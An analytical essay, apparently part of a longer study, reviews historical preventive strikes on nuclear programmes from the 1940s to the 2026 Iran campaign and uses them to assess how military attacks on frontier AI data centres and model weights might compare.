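The Soviet atomic test made some Americans more eager for war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The air force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, privately asked in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his government formally ruled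 out preventive war the next year. By then Soviet bombers could have destroyed several European capitals in retaliation.

### China, 1963 to 1964

President John F. Kennedy worried that a Chinese bomb would weaken the US position throughout Asia and lead other countries to build their own. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show that his government also considered acting against the Chinese programme. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

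In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, listed possible ways to coerce China. They included sabotage by troops from Taiwan, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a single tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and China might not keep to a treaty it signed under pressure.

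They expected much better results if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved, and Kennedy's advisers liked the idea. Foster told a White House meeting that the two powers together could handle China even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) recounts that officials cut that phrase from the published record. But when an American envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. He thought having the bomb would make China more restrained, since countries without it shouted the loudest.

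The administration then considered acting without him. General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington in September to propose commando raids. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

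Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether attacking China's nuclear programme was worthwhile. He concluded in October 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, and might meanwhile retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also warned that Washington might not have found all the targets.

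American analysts acknowledged substantial gaps in their knowledge in their July 1963 estimate, published in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they believed was unfinished. A raid on Baotou in 1964 would have left the more important plant running.

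In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They kept the option of bombing China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. They also approached the Soviet ambassador one last time, but he assumed that China would get the bomb. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, although analysts had not expected it to be ready before 1965.

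Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter, and that the coming election may also have made President Johnson cautious. Officials who accepted Robert Johnson's analysis also no longer expected a shift in power large enough to justify a war.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union sounded out the United States about attacking the same programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a border island in March 1969, and China was building a nuclear force that could soon threaten Soviet cities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. In September a journalist with links to the KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike.

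Soviet bombers and missiles could have wrecked the Chinese nuclear sites that Moscow knew about. But China already had some nuclear weapons, and Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying them all. They also had to expect a long war against an enormous army on a border thousands of kilometres long. American officials also did not encourage an attack.

Historians disagree about how serious Moscow was. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of such cases, judges that Moscow seriously contemplated a strike. Yet a government planning a surprise attack would have had good reason not to ask foreign diplomats about it. The hints may have been meant mainly to bring China into negotiations it had refused. If so, they succeeded. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, border talks began in October, and China kept its nuclear weapons. Before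 the talks, Chinese leaders were still so afraid of a surprise attack that they left Beijing and put their forces on alert, which could have started the war the talks were meant to prevent.

### India, Israel and Kahuta in the 1980s

India had a larger army than Pakistan and had beaten it in 1971. A Pakistani bomb would have cancelled much of that advantage. Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, so an attacker could have set the programme back by destroying one plant. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to attack the plant with Israel's help in 1982 and 1984. She approved plans for a strike but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann also reports that her son Rajiv took up the idea in 1986 and 1987.

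Israel worried that Pakistan might share the bomb with Arab states. Kahuta was too far away for Israel to raid without help, but Indian airfields would have put it within range. Much of what is known about Israel and India's joint planning comes from journalists' interviews, so the details are uncertain.

India knew where the plant was but not how much enriched uranium it had produced. It also knew that Pakistan could respond in kind. India's main nuclear research centre is at Trombay, on the edge of Mumbai, and an attack on its reactors could have spread radioactive material over one of the world's largest cities. Pakistani officials considered striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Indian leaders also feared, as one put it, that "the international community would condemn us".

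In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Each had installations the other could easily hit, so the promise was useful to both. Both kept their weapons programmes and tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In the early 1990s, international inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In spring 1994, North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. American officials feared that it would use such bombs to threaten South Korea and Japan, or sell plutonium abroad.

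The Pentagon was confident that it could destroy the Yongbyon site with precision weapons. But North Korea had thousands of guns near the border, many within range of Seoul. Commanders estimated that a full war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months, not counting civilians. American intelligence could see Yongbyon from above but could not tell whether North Korea had already hidden enough plutonium for a bomb or two elsewhere. A successful raid might therefore have started a war without removing the nuclear threat.

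William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that the government was "prepared to risk a war to stop" the programme, according to Fuhrmann. President Bill Clinton was preparing to seek sanctions and send more troops when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and got the North Koreans to agree to freeze the programme. A formal agreement followed in October and held for eight years. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

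### Which programmes attracted attackers

These cases are a small and possibly unusual sample. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the wartime and peacetime attacks they could find from 1941 to 2000 on nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. They also included cases in which a government seriously considered an attack, meaning that its leaders authorised one, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private at cabinet level. Public threats and newspaper speculation were not enough.

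The same two political scientists counted 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, all but one before 2001. Several were repeated raids on the same site. For attacks that governments considered but did not carry out, Fuhrmann's later survey names about ten pairs of attacker and target up to 2000. In three of these, the target already had nuclear weapons, so they fall outside the statistical study.

The study compares these cases with the many pairs of states in which nobody considered an attack. Three things made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

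- The two states had a history of violent conflict.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

The prospect of retaliation and international condemnation had no clear deterrent effect. This seems inconsistent with the cases of Kahuta and North Korea, where officials on both sides talked about retaliation a great deal. The discrepancy may be partly because a government that plans an attack and then drops it out of fear still counts as a case of considering an attack. Fear of retaliation might therefore do a lot to prevent bombing even if it does little to prevent planning.

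Researchers reran the analysis with the original data and got the same estimate as Fuhrmann and Kreps for the effect of past conflict, which rules out a computing error. But secret plans are easier to find in countries that open their archives, so the dataset would probably look different if Russia and China declassified as much as the United States.

The theory has been tested once since. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The forecast was wrong, but Israel and Iran had exchanged missile and air strikes the year before, so the bombings still fit the theory that past conflict matters. Attacks may also be getting more common. In *Turning a Blind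 Eye*, Horschig compiled a newer dataset covering 1942 to 2023 and found an overall rising trend.

The United States would be an unusual target by these standards. According to Fuhrmann, every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic. He suggests that other governments expect democracies to behave more predictably because courts and legislatures restrain their leaders. These restraints would probably not reassure Beijing or Moscow about American superintelligence.

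### Attacking a programme that does not exist

Robert Johnson worried that a raid would miss hidden facilities in China. A government can also make the opposite mistake and attack a country that is hiding nothing. Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* how even a rational government might do this.

Debs and Monteiro point out that large, fast shifts in power usually come from a decision to invest in weapons, whereas most theories of preventive war treat a rival's growing power as something that just happens, like economic growth. If everyone could see the decision to arm, there would be no war. The rival would know that starting a weapons programme would bring an attack before the weapons were ready, so it would not start one. If it can hide the programme, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the weapons as an accomplished fact. Its opponent knows this, and may attack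 without firm evidence.

A simple example shows how often such an attack would be mistaken. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival secretly armed, and 10 if it fought a war to prevent this. Without evidence, the government attacks if it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 10%. If the rival armed often enough to keep that estimate above 10%, it would always be attacked, so arming would be pointless. But if it armed so rarely that the estimate stayed below 10%, the government would never attack without evidence, and arming would become attractive. The estimate therefore settles at 10%, where the rival sometimes arms and the government sometimes attacks. Nine out of ten attacks launched without evidence then hit a state that was not arming. If the government would lose 50 from the war instead of 10, half of these attacks would hit a state that was not arming.

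Mistaken wars are therefore more likely when a state expects to win easily. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had abandoned its nuclear weapons programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that it was rebuilding the programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that they thought were for enriching uranium. The State Department's analysts disagreed. American leaders also expected a quick and easy victory, so they needed less certainty than they would have against a stronger enemy. Saddam Hussein added to the uncertainty by hiding his weakness, which he later told an American interrogator he had not wanted Iran to discover.

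William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate, objected that imperfect information cannot explain this war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before it began. UN inspectors had also returned to Iraq, and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If uncertainty had been the only problem, the United States should have let them continue. Debs and Monteiro could answer that no inspection can prove that nothing is hidden, and that Iraq had deceived inspectors before. David Lake, replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, called their model an important addition but defended his own account, which puts more weight on misjudgements by both governments.

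Spaniel's argument is the stronger one on Iraq. The Bush administration also feared chemical and biological weapons, linked Iraq to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and wanted to replace its government. Iraq shows that a powerful state can go to war over a programme that no longer exists, but the administration had too many other motives for the case to confirm the model.

The logic also applies to AI, where a state could hide a new training method more easily than a uranium plant. But it applies mainly to attacks by strong states on weak ones, because a leading state would need much less evidence to attack a small country it suspected of running a forbidden project than a rival would need to attack a nuclear-armed leader.

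### Strong attackers and weak targets

The United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and India were all stronger than the countries whose programmes they considered attacking. The first three already had nuclear weapons, or in Israel's case almost certainly did, and wanted to stop others from getting them. Many arguments about AI assume the reverse, that a state without the technology would threaten the state that leads in it.

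In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) tested whether unequal strength makes preventive conflict more likely. His sample includes 113 cases in which one of two rivals had a nuclear programme. He estimated a 16% chance of conflict for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq. The chance was about 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq, when the stronger state was the one that stood to lose relative power.

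His two reasons are that a war against a weak state costs less and that its outcome is more certain. A strong state may therefore fight to prevent a modest loss of power, while one no stronger than its rival fights only to prevent a very large loss. In the worked example's terms, a state with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2 would fight if its later share fell below about 0.87. A state with *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 2 would take a good enough offer this year even if it expected nothing afterwards.

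Schub considers this good news for relations between the United States and China, which are closer to parity. It is less comforting if AI produces a shift as large as some forecasters expect.

Some weaker states did plan or carry out attacks. Egypt had a large army in 1967 but proved much weaker than Israel once the fighting began.

| Weaker state | Target | Help it sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
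| Taiwan, 1963–65 | China's nuclear sites | US transport and technical support | Washington studied the idea, then declined |
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel's Dimona reactor | Possibly Soviet help | Israel attacked first |
| Libya, 1981 | Dimona | Iraqi and Soviet cooperation | Neither showed much interest |
| Pakistan, 1984 | Indian nuclear sites | None known | No attack |
| Iraq, 1991 | Dimona | None known | Its missiles missed |

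Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had the strongest motive. He saw his government as China's chief target, and after the 1964 test he demanded an attack before China could put its bombs on missiles or aircraft. But he needed American help, and the United States did not want a war with China. Libya also needed help that its potential partners were unwilling to give. A weak state that fears a rival's AI would probably also look for a powerful ally, and the ally would have its own reasons to refuse.

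The Egyptian case suggests another danger, that a state which fears an attack on its nuclear programme may strike first. Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona in May 1967, and Israeli leaders feared that an attack on the reactor might follow. Israel had other reasons for going to war that June, but the flights added to the pressure to strike first. Iraq fired its missiles at Dimona during a war it was already losing, so it had little left to protect.

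During the Second World War, British and Norwegian forces attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. This case comes closer to the AI argument in one respect, because the Allies thought they were attacking the leader in the race for a bomb, although Germany was far behind. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so the attacks carried little risk of starting a war.

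The Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 is probably the closest match for a state that is behind in AI in peacetime. It had the largest army in Europe, and its main rival had a new weapon that could destroy its cities. Joseph Stalin could have threatened to invade Western Europe unless the Americans stopped making bombs. Instead, he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb and relied on spies inside the American project. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

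The Soviet Union took four years to catch up. A state that could steal the leading state's AI models might hope to do the same, although automated research could make the stolen models obsolete much sooner. Stalin also had no practical way to bomb factories in Tennessee and Washington State, whereas Russia and China now have missiles that can reach the United States.

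## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved, and how far AI is comparable

Attackers have usually damaged the nuclear sites they targeted. How long this delayed the programme is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how it would have gone without the attack. A good estimate has to account for what the attack destroyed, how fast the state could replace it, and whether the state then tried harder or gave up.

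### Norwegian heavy water, 1943 to 1944

German physicists needed heavy water, a rare form of water, for an experimental reactor, and their main source was the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans had the plant working again within months. In November well over a hundred American bombers attacked it. Most of their bombs missed, but the raid persuaded the Germans to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

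These attacks ended the supply of heavy water from Norway. The best estimate is that they delayed a German reactor experiment by some months and a bomb by close to nothing, because the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and had left the physicists with a small research project.

### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli agents damaged its cores with explosives in France in April 1979, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Iran bombed the site in September 1980, early in its war with Iraq, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes, before it had operated.

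Many people believe the raid kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that even a shorter delay was enough, because Iraq's defeat in 1991 led to inspections that stopped it from ever getting a bomb. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of the case the best. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that Iraq could not solve the supply and engineering problems in time.

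Reiter doubts that the reactor was much use for making bombs. Estimates of its potential annual plutonium output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5, so Iraq would have needed five years by the CIA's estimate, or seven to eight months by Israel's, to make enough for one. Diverting that much would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians, and extra fuel that Iraq had to get from France.

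It is less certain how strictly Iraq's suppliers would have policed it. The Independent (2021) describes declassified American files in which officials worried that French and Italian contractors were competing to sell weapons to Iraq, and that Italy might add advanced nuclear technology to win a deal. France had strong reasons to stop an Iraqi bomb, but a supplier that wants more orders also has a reason to be lenient.

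Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources to show that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons.

According to Reiter, Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on the programme and later to run it. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq meanwhile stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

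Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Saddam wanted before 1981. Reiter thinks Saddam already wanted a bomb, and cites an order he gave his scientists in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reactor was meant to build expertise that Iraq could use later if it acquired a more suitable reactor. If Reiter is right, the raid sped up an existing project, and some of the programme's later growth might have happened anyway, since Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran.

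The claim that the raid decisively delayed an Iraqi bomb looks weak in either case. In 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the part useful for bombs), and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Tamsett is right that enrichment went slowly, but Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a bomb, and they would have faced most of the same design problems with plutonium. Iraq would therefore probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked the reactor. Much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who contradict one another, so the exact dates and sums are less reliable than the general picture.

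### When an attack backfires

The dispute over Osirak turns on two quantities, the work that an attack destroys and the extra effort that it provokes. Suppose that a state needs *R* more years to finish a project at its present pace. An attack destroys *L* years' worth of work, and the state then works *k* times as fast as before. It now finishes in (*R* + *L*)/*k* years instead of *R*, so the attack delays it only if

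*k* < 1 + *L*/*R*.

| Years left before the attack (*R*) | Years of work destroyed (*L*) | Speed-up that cancels the attack (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A state that is far from finishing when it is attacked can make up for the attack by speeding up only a little. That was roughly Iraq's position in 1981. Tamsett argues that *L* was larger than the loss of the reactor alone, because it included what Iraq lost by switching to enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer argues that *k* rose a great deal. Damage reports after an attack are almost entirely about *L*, which is partly visible in satellite images, though *k* may matter more. *k* can also fall to zero if the state gives up.

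### Syria in 2007 and the Stuxnet worm

As far as anyone knows, Syria gave up its nuclear programme after Israel attacked it. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said it was a nearly complete reactor of a North Korean type, well suited to making plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond.

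The strike on Al-Kibar was the clearest success, because Syria is not known to have revived the programme. Syria had a single site and relied on foreign help, and the civil war that began in 2011 left it unable to start again.

Stuxnet, a computer worm probably written by the United States and Israel, did much less damage. It changed the speed at which centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spun while showing their operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials later estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the machines within months and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, and once security researchers found it in 2010, Iran knew what to defend against.

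### Whether bombing slows proliferation

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) found in *Attacking the Atom* that some attacks on nuclear programmes hindered the target's ability to build nuclear weapons, but that this depended on conditions that might not recur. Fuhrmann and Kreps explained in 2012 that Israel succeeded against Iraq and Syria because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. Attacks could also hinder a programme indirectly by making it disreputable, as when France declined to help Iraq after Israel's 1981 attack.

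Attacks during wars were often less successful. In 1991 the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks without knowing where most of its nuclear facilities were. American planners began with two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors could walk through the buildings and question the staff, and they dismantled what the bombing had missed.

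Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactors at Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1988. The German builders did not return, and the first reactor started up only in 2011, after Russia had taken over the work. Iran had begun a secret centrifuge programme in about 1985. The war with Iraq gave Iran many reasons to want a deterrent, so the air raids may have had little to do with that decision. But they halted work on the plant that inspectors could watch and left the centrifuge programme untouched.

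Braut-Hegghammer's short policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that is partway there may either give up or rebuild. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have careers invested in the programme, so an attack may speed it up. She put Iran in this last group in 2011. Fuhrmann and Kreps were also pessimistic about bombing Iran, because it had dispersed its sites, might be hiding others, and had enough engineers of its own to rebuild quickly.

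### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and the enrichment plant deep under a mountain at Fordow. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, and an unfinished research reactor at Khondab. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American air base in Qatar. The fighting ended in a ceasefire after twelve days.

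Nobody seriously disputes that the strikes did heavy damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that they destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, every machine installed at the three enrichment sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

Officials dispute how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme. An early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a delay of only a few months (Fortune, 2025). President Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the programme, and the White House called the leaked report "flat-out wrong", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Israeli military estimated a delay of years, according to Ynet's *Iran's nuclear program 'set back by years,' IDF says* (2025).

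Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that American analysts tend to count the time until Iran could launch a nuclear weapon, while Israeli analysts count the time until it could deploy a crude device. News reports also confused the length of the delay with the time Iran still needed. The estimates came within days of the attack, when nobody outside Iran had seen the underground halls. Any assessment of the damage there "must be speculative", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

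More than a year later, satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or was rebuilding its above-ground centrifuge factories, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The pause has already lasted longer than the leaked American estimate. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The agency was judging how fast Iran could recover, and Iran may have waited because it expected anything it rebuilt to be bombed. So far, Iran has not rebuilt fairly quickly, as Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected it to.

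### The missing uranium

Iran's ability to make a bomb depends more on its uranium than on its buildings. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It would need little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons, and would then be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors had verified almost all of this uranium, but the agency has been unable to check it since and says it can give no information on where it is now.

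Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium is in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank. The Institute for Science and International Security guesses from outside that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, though later images showed no sign that Iran had tried to remove anything.

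James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the press in the summer of 2026 that he thought Iran could produce a bomb in under a year. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, estimates that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon within weeks if it recovered its stockpile and had about 100 advanced centrifuges. The 2025 strikes put about 220 times that number of centrifuges out of action. Turning the material into a working bomb would take longer, but destroying more than 99% of a country's centrifuges may still not be enough if its uranium stockpile survives.

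### The campaign of 2026 and how far it spread

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their aims went well beyond its nuclear sites, and American officials spoke of changing its government, so this campaign is less clear evidence of what strikes on a nuclear programme can do.

The IAEA confirmed from satellite images that the attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab. A structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr was also damaged. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes an assessment by the same Washington institute, which found that the strikes ravaged the facilities Iran would need to turn uranium into a weapon and killed staff central to that work. But by the summer nobody had attacked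 Pickaxe Mountain, a complex near Natanz that Iran is building deep enough to survive the heaviest conventional bombs. Construction there had continued after the 2025 strikes.

Iran's response was much broader than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states, where it also hit Amazon's data centres. It blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Several Gulf states attacked Iran in turn, and Hezbollah and Israel resumed fighting in Lebanon. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the station then needed backup diesel generators. In October Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. Two ceasefires failed to end the war, which had cost the US military about $48 billion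 by November.

Iraq did not retaliate in 1981, nor did Syria in 2007, and Iran kept its response short in 2025. In 2026 the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day and seemed to want to remove the whole government, so Iranian leaders had little reason to limit their retaliation. A government that is attacked once and expects to survive may decide not to retaliate. A state that wanted to strike one AI project without starting a wider war would have to convince the government it was attacking that the strike was limited to that project, which would be difficult during a missile attack.

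### What inspectors lost

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

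Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025. In September the two agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures, but Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran still admitted inspectors to sites that had not been bombed. By 27 February 2026 they had visited all of these at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

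The war began the next day and inspections stopped again. Two days earlier, the agency's director had been at talks between the United States and Iran, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June, but by then they had visited no other site since the war began. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

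Iran says normal inspections are untenable while other states threaten it. The IAEA replied in February that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on the threats ending. The IAEA is right about Iran's obligations, but Iran's fear is understandable, since an accurate account of what survived the strikes would also help an attacker choose its next targets. Even before the second campaign, Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judged that the strikes had badly damaged verification as well as Iran's programme.

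Attackers in earlier decades also hit sites that were open to inspectors. Many of the programmes in Fuhrmann's survey, including Osirak, were under IAEA inspection at the time. A state deciding whether to open its AI data centres to foreign inspectors would notice that inspection did not protect these nuclear sites from attack.

### Nuclear and AI programmes compared

Past attacks on nuclear programmes show that bombs can destroy equipment, and that the outcome then depends on what survives and how the victim reacts. AI differs from uranium on both points.

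| | Nuclear programmes | Frontier AI | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible and fixed the target is | Reactors are easy to see, but enrichment halls can go under mountains | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is invisible from outside | Makes it likelier |
| How quickly the owner can rebuild | Years if foreign suppliers refuse to help, less with home-grown expertise | Months or years for a large site, but other sites can take over its work | Makes it less useful |
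| Whether the knowledge or product survives | Most engineers survive, and in Iran the uranium probably did | Most researchers survive, and so do copies of the model | Makes it much less useful |
| How much civilian activity depends on it | Little for enrichment, a lot for power stations | A great deal | Mostly makes it less likely |
| Who owns it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Could go either way |
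| Whether the home state can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Almost never, in the attacks so far | Yes, for the United States and China | Makes it much less likely |

An AI data centre would be easier to find than Iraq's hidden workshops were. The largest sites draw about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, and they need power lines and cooling equipment that show up on satellite images. Air defences rarely protect them. But an attacker would also have to know which site mattered. A building used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, so an attacker could easily misidentify its target, as the United States did with Baotou, and bomb the wrong place.

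Replacing a destroyed site can be quick. xAI said it set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Most projects take longer, however, and an attack that destroyed a large share of the world's advanced chips would create a shortage that extra spending couldn't fix immediately. If China were attacked, the United States could worsen that shortage by tightening its export controls, much as France's refusal to rebuild Osirak added to the damage in Iraq. The United States could find replacements much more easily, because its companies and allies design and make most of the chips.

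A company whose data centres are attacked may not even need to rebuild them to continue its AI research. Suppose it has ten equal data centres and uses four for research and six for customers. If an attack destroyed three, the company could keep four for research and leave three for customers. The attacker would have to destroy seven before research had to slow. Enrichment plants have no such reserve, because nearly all of their centrifuges already do the work that the attacker wants to stop. An attack on an AI developer might therefore do more harm to customers such as hospitals, banks and shops than to the project that alarmed the attacker.

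A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save copies during training, so a company that lost a data centre halfway through a training run might lose only a few hours' work, plus the time it took to continue somewhere else. Iran's uranium survived because it was underground in sturdy cylinders, whereas a model's weights would survive because someone had copied them to another building, and an attacker could never be sure that it had destroyed every copy.

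Weights on a drive can't do anything, though, until someone loads them onto a large number of chips. If the danger comes from running thousands of copies of a model as automated researchers, an attack on the chips could still slow it down. The victim would not have to repeat the training if the weights survived, but it would be short of computers to run the model on. This is the strongest argument for bombing an AI project, and it holds only if the attacker can destroy most of the victim's advanced chips, rather than a few well-known sites.

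Civilian use should make a government more reluctant to attack, because the victims would include its own banks and companies if they relied on the same services. But civilian use might tempt a government that was already at war and wanted to damage the enemy's economy. The effect of private ownership is harder to assess. A company's shareholders might prefer to drop a project that draws attacks, whereas Saddam could order his scientists to start again. But a government whose leading company had just been bombed might take over the work, pay for it from the defence budget and drop the safety rules that slowed it down. In the terms used above, *k* would then rise. The project would also become more secretive, as Iraq's did after 1981, and rivals would know much less about it.

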